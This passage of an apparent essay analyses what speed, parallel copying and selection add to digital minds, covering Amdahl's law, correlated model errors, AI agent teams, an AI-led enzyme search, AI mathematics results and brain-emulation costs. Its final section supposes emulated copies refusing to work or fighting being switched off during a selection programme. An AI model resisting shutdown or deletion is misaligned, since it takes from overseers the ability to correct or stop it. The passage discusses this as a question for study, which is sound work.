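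Others dispute that this is a limit of reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because a model that never solves a hard problem has no correct attempts to learn from, and practice on easier versions may help it solve one for the first time. Yue and colleagues also leave room for better methods, and suggest training for longer, exploring more widely and letting models interact with an environment over many steps.

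The dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time. The base model could already do the proof by the standard of pass@*k*, given millions of attempts and somebody to recognise the right one. But for anyone who wants the proof, the trained model can do something that the base model can't. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts.

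The clearest case of such training surpassing every human is in board games, where programs learned Go and chess by playing against themselves. Yue and colleagues contrast the new strategies found in games like Go with what they saw in language models. Games suit this training because the rules determine exactly who has won, and because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the test gets harder as the player improves. Nobody has an equally good test of scientific judgement or wisdom.

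## What speed and many parallel copies add

The operator of a digital mind can benefit from speed and copying without selection. She can run the mind faster, or run a thousand copies in parallel, and then delete them all without improving the template. Any gain then comes from speed and numbers alone. If Deutsch is right that minds differ only in speed and memory, selection would add little to this. The size of the gain depends mostly on the task.

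### Dividing one task among many copies

Ten copies of an emulated lawyer can read ten boxes of documents in the time that one copy takes to read one. But somebody has to decide what the case is about before the reading starts, and somebody has to turn ten sets of notes into one argument afterwards. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that steps like these limit the value of extra processors. If *n* copies can share out a fraction *p* of the work, and one copy has to do the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

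1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

Suppose the lawyers can divide 95 per cent of the work on a case among themselves. Ten copies finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 16.8 times as fast and a thousand copies 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never reach 20 times, because the other 5 per cent of the work takes the same time however many copies there are. Going from a hundred copies to a thousand adds less speed than going from one to five.

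Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand copies spend 95 per cent of a week reading, and one of them spends the other 5 per cent planning and writing, they do work that would take a single copy about 950 weeks. This is a huge gain for a firm with a warehouse full of documents, but it does little for a case that depends on one difficult point of law.

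The law also overstates the gain from adding copies, since it leaves out the work of coordinating them. Ten copies that all need to consult one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Copies of one person would understand each other's shorthand, but reading it would still take time.

### What a faster mind can do

Speeding up the whole mind avoids Amdahl's limit, because a faster lawyer also plans and writes faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. On that reasoning, one mathematician at a thousand times human speed needs about as much computing power as a thousand copies at human speed, and far less memory. She can do the copies' work one part at a time, and can also follow a long chain of reasoning that none of them would have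 time to finish.

So an operator who cares only about output should prefer speed to copies until the hardware can't go any faster. If that limit is about five times human speed, as the 2026 memo on emulation estimates, most of the growth in output would have to come from copies.

A fast mind may also have to wait for slower events outside it. Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores this with a sealed room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. A researcher inside gains time but has only what she brought with her. If her hard drive fails or she needs to ask a colleague a question, she may wait up to a year. Nobody outside can tell her that her approach won't work, and she comes out a year older. Branwen finds a few uses for the room, such as giving a hedge fund's analysts a year's start on their rivals, but none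 that would change the world.

An emulation running 365 times as fast as a person would escape most of these problems. It could use the internet, although a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. While it waited, it could switch to another task or slow itself down. Its body wouldn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without growing old, though Hanson's worry that minds grow inflexible with experience would still apply. Gwern Branwen suspects that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing a mind shut in the room.

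Amdahl's formula applies here too, with *n* as the speed-up and waiting as the part that gets no faster. A mathematician who needs the outside world for 1 per cent of her working time would finish a project about 79 times as fast if she ran at 365 times human speed. At the same speed, a drug researcher who spends 70 per cent of her time waiting for experiments would finish only 1.4 times as fast. For the same reason, companies have a reason to replace people who use fast software tools, because as the tools speed up, the person accounts for nearly all of the time a task takes.

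None of this shows that more time leads to better ideas. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, the blogger jefftk (2013) recalls initially thinking that speed of thought wasn't what kept people from having better ideas, though he came to think that this underrated emulation. Whether more time helps probably depends on the problem. A year of thought per day would greatly help someone working on a proof that needs 10,000 careful steps, but it wouldn't much help someone who keeps returning to the same wrong approach.

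### Many attempts at the same problem

An operator can give a whole problem to every copy, rather than dividing it among them, and hope that one succeeds. If the copies differ enough to make their attempts independent, 300 attempts with a 1 per cent chance each give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance of success on each. An idea with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt therefore takes about three million attempts, which is a lot for a company with human staff but may not be for one whose staff are software.

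The rule is easy to misuse, because the same average success rate can result from two different situations. Suppose a model solves 1 per cent of a set of problems at the first attempt. It may have a 1 per cent chance on each problem, in which case 300 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case the other 299 attempts will solve nothing more.

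Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had a language model try to fix bugs in real software. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The chance must therefore have been tiny or zero for many of the remaining 44 per cent.

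Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof but also lets through 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If 1 per cent of attempts are correct, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, about 99 per cent will be wrong. Harder problems therefore need a more reliable checker, because fewer attempts succeed. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker and picked answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them, the benefit of making more attempts levelled off after a few hundred.

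Research mathematics used to have this difficulty as well. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, removes much of the difficulty. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

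### Copies that make the same mistakes

Where there is no checker, copies can vote or average their answers. Suppose a thousand copies of an emulated engineer estimate the cost of a bridge. If their errors were independent, the average would be far more accurate than any single estimate. But the copies learned their trade from the same teachers and share the same habit of forgetting the drains. If any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* estimates is only as good as averaging

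*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones.

| Copies | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between copies is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent engineers, and so are a million. Correlation also makes majority votes less accurate. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the correlation between votes is 0.5, the majority is right only about 62 per cent of the time on a standard model of correlated votes, even with a thousand voters.

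The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made a well-known argument for mixed groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, each agent searched a circle of 2,000 random numbers for the highest, using its own fixed rule for how far ahead to look. When one agent got stuck, the next took over from the same place. A group of ten agents picked at random did slightly better than a group of the ten best, because the best agents had similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

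Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of agents outperforms a group of the top performers from a large enough pool. The theorem assumes that no type of agent always finds the best answer, but that every worse answer can be improved by at least one type. The top performers will all be of the single best type, so they get stuck wherever one of them does. The random group contains every type, so it never gets stuck.

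The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is nearly trivial. It compares a crowd of clones with a group that is assumed never to fail, and it shows very little about real committees, whose most able members are not clones.

This objection is strong against applying the theorem to universities or companies, but much weaker here, because a firm that copies its best mathematician a thousand times really does have a crowd of clones. The theorem gives that firm a reason to run some of its second-best mathematicians too, though it assumes, and so doesn't guarantee, that they will succeed where the best one fails.

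Although there are many AI systems today, they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

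The same thing happens with questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 replies were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. An operator who wants a thousand different ideas from a thousand copies may first have to make the copies different by changing their instructions, training or the model itself.

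### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where one agent can look at revenue while another looks at costs, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

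Amdahl's law predicts that teams will help little with the planning task, but it does not explain why they do harm. They do harm because the computing budget is fixed, so every message between agents uses computing that a single agent could have spent on the plan. No member of the team sees the whole problem, either. Errors also multiplied about 17-fold when members worked separately with nobody checking their work, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of a task. If that pattern holds for the much stronger models of 2026, teams will help them less on any given task, though people may also give them harder tasks.

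Teams of agents look better in comparisons that don't hold the budget constant. Anthropic reported in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own research test. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. On a related test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. Much of the teams' advantage may come from doing more work, which is still useful to anyone who can pay for it.

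Discussion doesn't reliably lead a team to its best member's answer either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models did worse than their best member, even when the other members were told which one it was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. A team of exact copies would at least avoid that problem, since no member would have more expertise than the others.

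### Nearly a thousand agents looking for enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the result of a search well suited to parallel copies. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional software sorts these enzymes by features listed in advance, so it misses anything odd in a new way. An expert reading the raw sequences might notice, but no expert has time to read hundreds of thousands.

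The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 each, roughly the length of two novels. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese newspaper report, describes the steps. The agents narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside a strange enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and referred the case to human reviewers.

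Anthropic calls the system ART. Its layout resembles CRISPR's, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

Some biologists dispute that this was a discovery. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said, "Many of us know about these systems." Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published, but it had shared information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said that its biologists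 can't see them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that would settle the question.

Others questioned the finding's importance. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's view that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. According to the article, though, narrowing 200,000 candidates down to a few is proper scientific work.

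Even if Mestre's worry is unfounded, his team's work shows that people could notice the repeats. The copies' advantage was that they could search everywhere in a day. Harrington's point is Amdahl's law applied to biology. If an expert would need three months for the search and nine more for the lab work, cutting the search to a day makes the whole project only about a third faster.

The copies also searched in the same way. Yoon and colleagues trace the agent's success to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. All 949 sessions would have had these signals, so the search was probably good at finding repeats. If the same model cannot detect some other kind of oddity, running another 949 sessions may not help.

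### Four thousand mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, counted computer-checkable proofs for about 45 per cent of the papers.

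The number of failures matters when judging a run like this, because ten solutions out of ten attempts would be evidence of a very different mind from ten out of a thousand. OpenAI had published ten similar results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried without success.

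Being able to try the model on thousands of problems clearly helped OpenAI in October. A mathematician may work seriously on only a few dozen in her career, and she has to guess in advance which ones will suit her. But if most solutions took only one prompt, few came from an operator making hundreds of attempts and keeping the best, although a single prompt can set off a great deal of computation.

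The most celebrated result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form

*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ (mod *p*)

where *p* is a large prime. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, the conjecture states that finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Earlier attempts at a proof relied on two ways of encoding information, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck on the limitations of both.

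Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. In the abstract of a lecture on the proof, reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she describes the innovation as "a new code construction". This construction avoids the limitations of the two older codes.

Her description makes it hard to attribute the result to speed and numbers alone. Able people had been working on the conjecture in parallel for more than twenty years, but they lacked one idea. Dividing the work wouldn't have supplied it, because the rest of the proof depends on having the right code. A model that found such a code was better at this problem than any of the specialists who had tried it.

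The result is weaker evidence of a mind that can think what humans can't. The new code fits into a kind of argument that specialists already understood, and within a month Moshkovitz was explaining it to an audience of nearly 200, although OpenAI's own write-up is hard for mathematicians to read. Following a proof is easier than finding one, but when another AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, Aaronson thought it very likely that people would have managed it themselves "with some more years". If the same is true of the Unique Games Conjecture, the model only found sooner what humans would have found themselves.

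The Aaronson–Ambainis proof also suggests that different models can succeed on different problems. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October results didn't include a proof, since he assumed OpenAI had tried to find one. The startup Physical Superintelligence then proved the conjecture using its own research software and an unreleased version of Claude, though Aaronson doesn't know how much the software contributed. One case is weak evidence, but it is what Hong and Page would expect.

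An experiment could better distinguish the effect of a model's quality from the effect of the number of copies. Researchers could give an older, weaker model the Unique Games problem a million times and check the attempts with Lean. If the older model found the new code even once, enough copies could have made up for its weakness. If it never did, the newer model would have an ability that a million copies of the older one lacked.

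## What it takes to emulate a human brain and what each copy would cost

Running another copy of an AI model requires only more chips, but nobody can yet run even one emulation of a human brain. Making the first would take three steps: scanning the brain's wiring, learning the rules by which its neurons act and change, and running the resulting model on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress on all three and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

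A language model trained on everything a person has written would not be an emulation of their brain, even if it imitated their style and opinions well. A diary, for example, contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If someone asked a model trained on the diary about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

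### Scanning the wiring

To map the connections in a brain, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The method destroys the brain, so using it on a living person would kill them.

The first complete connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. In September 2026 an international group published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per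 neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron is falling, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project that aims to give more biologists access to the equipment.

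Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. As of 2025, the largest piece mapped in detail was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Teams were working towards ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

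The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong, estimates what a complete human brain scan would take. The ideas are djbinder's, but Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see individual connections between neurons. djbinder estimates that the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost around $4 billion if engineers could combine this method with the fastest available optics. Expansion microscopy can also show which proteins are present at each connection, which electron microscopes mostly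 can't.

People or software would then have to check the tracing. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample, which comes to about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a newer Google tool can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 18 billion hours. However, checking is the part of the job that AI can most easily take over.

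### Learning how neurons behave

A wiring diagram doesn't explain what the neurons do. One of the simplest models of a neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire", treats it as a leaky container that fills with electric charge. If *V* is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, then at each small step in time

*V* becomes *kV* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *k* is slightly less than 1, so the voltage leaks away. Each *s* is 1 if a neighbouring neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and each *w* is the strength of the connection from that neighbour, which is negative if the connection is inhibitory. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero.

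A scan shows roughly how strong each connection is, because larger connections tend to be stronger. It shows much less about how neurons differ in their thresholds, or the chemicals that change how they respond. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because worm neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their connections.

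Recordings of living brains would help researchers fill in the missing details, but no team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

Researchers already use evolutionary algorithms to fit models of single neurons, breeding from the versions that best match recordings from a real neuron. But very different versions can match the same recordings equally well, so the selected version may behave wrongly in new conditions.

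The hardest rules to work out are those for plasticity, the changes in connections by which a brain learns and remembers. In the formula above, plasticity changes the *w*'s. Some changes fade within seconds and others last for hours, while over days or weeks a brain grows new connections and loses old ones. Scientists understand the slower changes least. The microscopes that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections throughout a brain as it learns.

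Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then preserve and examine them at different times. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. This expense might not recur for each person scanned, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules.

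A model could instead learn directly from recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model might predict what brains typically do without reproducing any particular person's memories or skills.

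### A worm, a fly and a dispute about uploading

The most advanced simulated worm, BAAIWorm, senses its surroundings and crawls in a realistic zigzag. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems claimed a further advance when it released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, without explaining what the figure measured.

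Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, connected as in a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It converts that activity into simple instructions, such as "turn" or "walk forward", and a separate model of the body carries them out.

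The body model already contained controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, argues that the video would have looked much the same if Eon had replaced the brain with a short script that told the body to groom if dusty, feed if it touched sugar and otherwise walk. Eon also didn't simulate any of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses to turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

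For *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them. The virtual fly walked, although the worm has no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepts that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

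These criticisms count strongly against the video, but a simple model with the right connections can evidently reproduce some of what a brain does. Before Eon added a body, Shiu and others had used the same brain model to predict which neurons respond to particular sensations and to identify the pathways behind feeding and grooming.

The male fly map prompted more demonstrations in September. In one, a fly's brain seemed to play a video game. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that the demonstration's maker had trained the brain on a single music track and that the brain made little use of visual input. According to Futurism, Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one.

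### Why an emulation has to be able to learn

Neither the worm model nor the fly model can learn. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's model has no rules for plasticity, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. A human emulation with the same limitation couldn't learn from training, which would rule out most of what Shulman proposes.

An experimenter could still alter the wiring of an emulated mathematician and give each variant a quick test, such as a two-minute puzzle. But selecting the variants that do well on such puzzles is a poor way to find one that could spend a year on a hard proof.

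Slightly wrong rules for plasticity might cause subtler problems. djbinder compares the likely effect to that of long-term drug use: the person would still be recognisable, but their mood, learning and personality would change. Every copy would inherit the fault. If an altered copy lost interest in mathematics after six months, the experimenter might not know whether the alteration or a flaw in the original emulation was the cause.

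### From operations per second to chips

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain vary widely, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* used a median of 10¹⁸.

| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
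| AI Impacts, low | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, low | 10¹⁵ |
| djbinder, after savings | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| AI Impacts, median | 10¹⁸ |
| djbinder, before savings | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| AI Impacts, high | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, high | 10³⁰ |

The memo starts from a fairly detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, in which each neuron has five compartments and its connections weaken and recover with use. Simulating the connections takes about 98 per cent of the computing. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the regular arithmetic that AI models use, but only about 6.7 × 10¹³ on the irregular arithmetic of a brain simulation. The model would therefore need about 200,000 chips, and several times more if the chips had to fetch every connection's state from memory 10,000 times a second.

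Updating every connection at every time step is mostly unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a given connection receives no signal at nearly every step. A program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives could cut the total computing by a factor of 10 to 50. Simulating long-term plasticity would roughly double the computing and memory needed for each connection. That is a fairly small increase, but no one yet knows the rules the simulation would have to follow.

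After these changes, the main limit is memory. The chips have to hold the current state of 170 trillion connections, which djbinder estimates at 3 to 5 petabytes, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The memo concludes that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central figure of 20,000. Dividing the total memory by the memory per chip gives 37,500 to 62,500, so the central figure seems to require a more compact way of storing the state. Pruning unimportant connections might achieve this, but nobody knows how many an emulation could lose.

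The supercomputer El Capitan could hold all this. It has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Running the emulation at a useful speed is harder. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, and each second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate.

### How fast an emulation could think

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and according to djbinder, all the chips must finish one step and exchange results before they start the next. An emulation running at *N* times human speed therefore has 100/*N* microseconds for each step. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times human speed,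 a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

More chips would shorten the calculation but wouldn't remove the delay in sending messages between them. At 100 times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Hanson's typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, which would leave a tenth of a microsecond per step.

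Real nerves are slow, which offers a partial way round this. If a signal takes five milliseconds to travel between two distant parts of the brain, the chips simulating those parts needn't exchange messages at every step. Even at a thousand times human speed, they would have five microseconds to deliver the signal. Chips simulating neighbouring tissue would have much less time. By djbinder's figures, the calculation alone would also need at least 2.2 million H100s for one mind. The fivefold limit therefore comes from today's chips and networks, and Hanson's speeds would need much better ones.

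### The price of copies and of selecting among them

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation needs that many chips for their memory, and they could run it at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. djbinder compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior professional, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

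Large numbers of copies would be out of reach. The memo, using a forecast, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. All of them together could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of them could run 20. A million copies would need

1,000,000 × 20,000 = 20 billion chips

or 500 times the world's stock.

A selection programme could use fewer copies, but each would have to run for long enough to show what it could do. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 variants for a month of their own time in each of ten rounds. With 720 hours in a month, that is

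1,000 × 720 × 10 = 7.2 million hours of thought

At $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, the programme would cost about $58 billion to $288 billion. If all 1,000 variants ran at once, they would occupy half of the world's AI chips for two to ten months. A more ambitious programme of a hundred rounds, with a year for each variant, would cost roughly $7 trillion to $35 trillion. These figures exclude the cost of the original scan and of marking the tests.

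The experimenter could save a great deal by dropping bad variants early. If most alterations do obvious harm, she could test all 1,000 variants for an hour, the best 100 for a day and the best ten for a month. That would take 10,600 hours per round instead of 720,000, and ten rounds would cost about $0.8 billion to $4.2 billion. But the saving depends on how well short tests predict the results of long ones. A variant that learns slowly but thinks deeply might be dropped before its strength became apparent.

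### What cheaper hardware or simpler emulations would change

Hardware will presumably get cheaper, but memory has improved more slowly than processing power. In a comparison by Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory, so memory doubled a little less often than every two years. If the price of an emulation's hardware halved every two years, the cost of an hour of its thought would fall to $200 in about 11 to 15 years.

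Simpler emulations could save much more. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work, thousands of times fewer than a detailed simulation needs. The table below shows what the programme of ten one-month rounds would cost under different assumptions, without early elimination.

| Chips per emulation | Speed | Cost per hour of thought | Cost of programme |
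|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Human | $40,000 | $288 billion |
| 20,000 | Five times human | $8,000 | $58 billion |
| 200 | Five times human | $80 | $576 million |
| 1 | Human | $2 | $14 million |

A university could afford the programme if the last row were realistic. That row assumes that a single chip could do the calculations and hold a human mind in its memory. To fit, the mind would have to be stored in a far more compact form than a list of the brain's connections.

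One way to get such a representation is distillation, in which a neural network learns to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could work for how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To train the network on those long-term changes, someone might first have to run the expensive emulation for years. A selection programme would need the network to reproduce them, because it depends on variants that can learn.

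### Why purpose-built AI would probably win

The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips, as the memo assumes. Testing 1,000 variants of such a model for ten months at the same price for computing would cost about $115 million to $230 million, hundreds or thousands of times less than testing emulations. Smaller models cost even less to test. When AI agents searched for ways to improve the behavior of small language models in August 2026, each attempt used one chip for about half an hour, or roughly a dollar's worth of computing.

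djbinder expects AI to keep this advantage even if emulations become much cheaper. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy and materials, and much of what they do has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation has to reproduce all of it, whereas an AI developer can leave out whatever doesn't help. Developers can also inspect and change an AI system more easily than a brain whose workings nobody designed.

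The cost comparison is only fair for work that AI can do. AI models still judge research proposals poorly, for example, so somebody might pay $8,000 an hour for a copy of a person with exceptional judgement, but only if she were unavailable in person or they had a reason to want several of her at once.

Emulations are also likely to arrive late. The memo quotes an estimate by Maximilian Schons that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. Schons adds that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. Highly capable AI could speed up the work, but neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature and tissue takes weeks to prepare. Even then, djbinder thinks a human emulation would probably take at least a year.

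The order might change if governments stopped development of more powerful AI but let work on emulation continue. The memo gives about a 1 per cent chance that both emulations would be useful for safety and countries would agree to such a pause.

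## What selection would do to the copies, and whether it would be right

A programme that tested a thousand variants in each of ten rounds would create 10,000 minds and keep one. If the others refused to work or fought being switched off, the programme might fail. How a digital mind would regard its own deletion therefore matters in practice as well as morally.

### Whether a copy should fear deletion

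Suppose an emulated mathematician agrees to let an experimenter make a thousand altered copies of her, test them for a month and keep only the best one. Beforehand, she might reasonably wonder whether she will gain a thousand lives or die 999 times.

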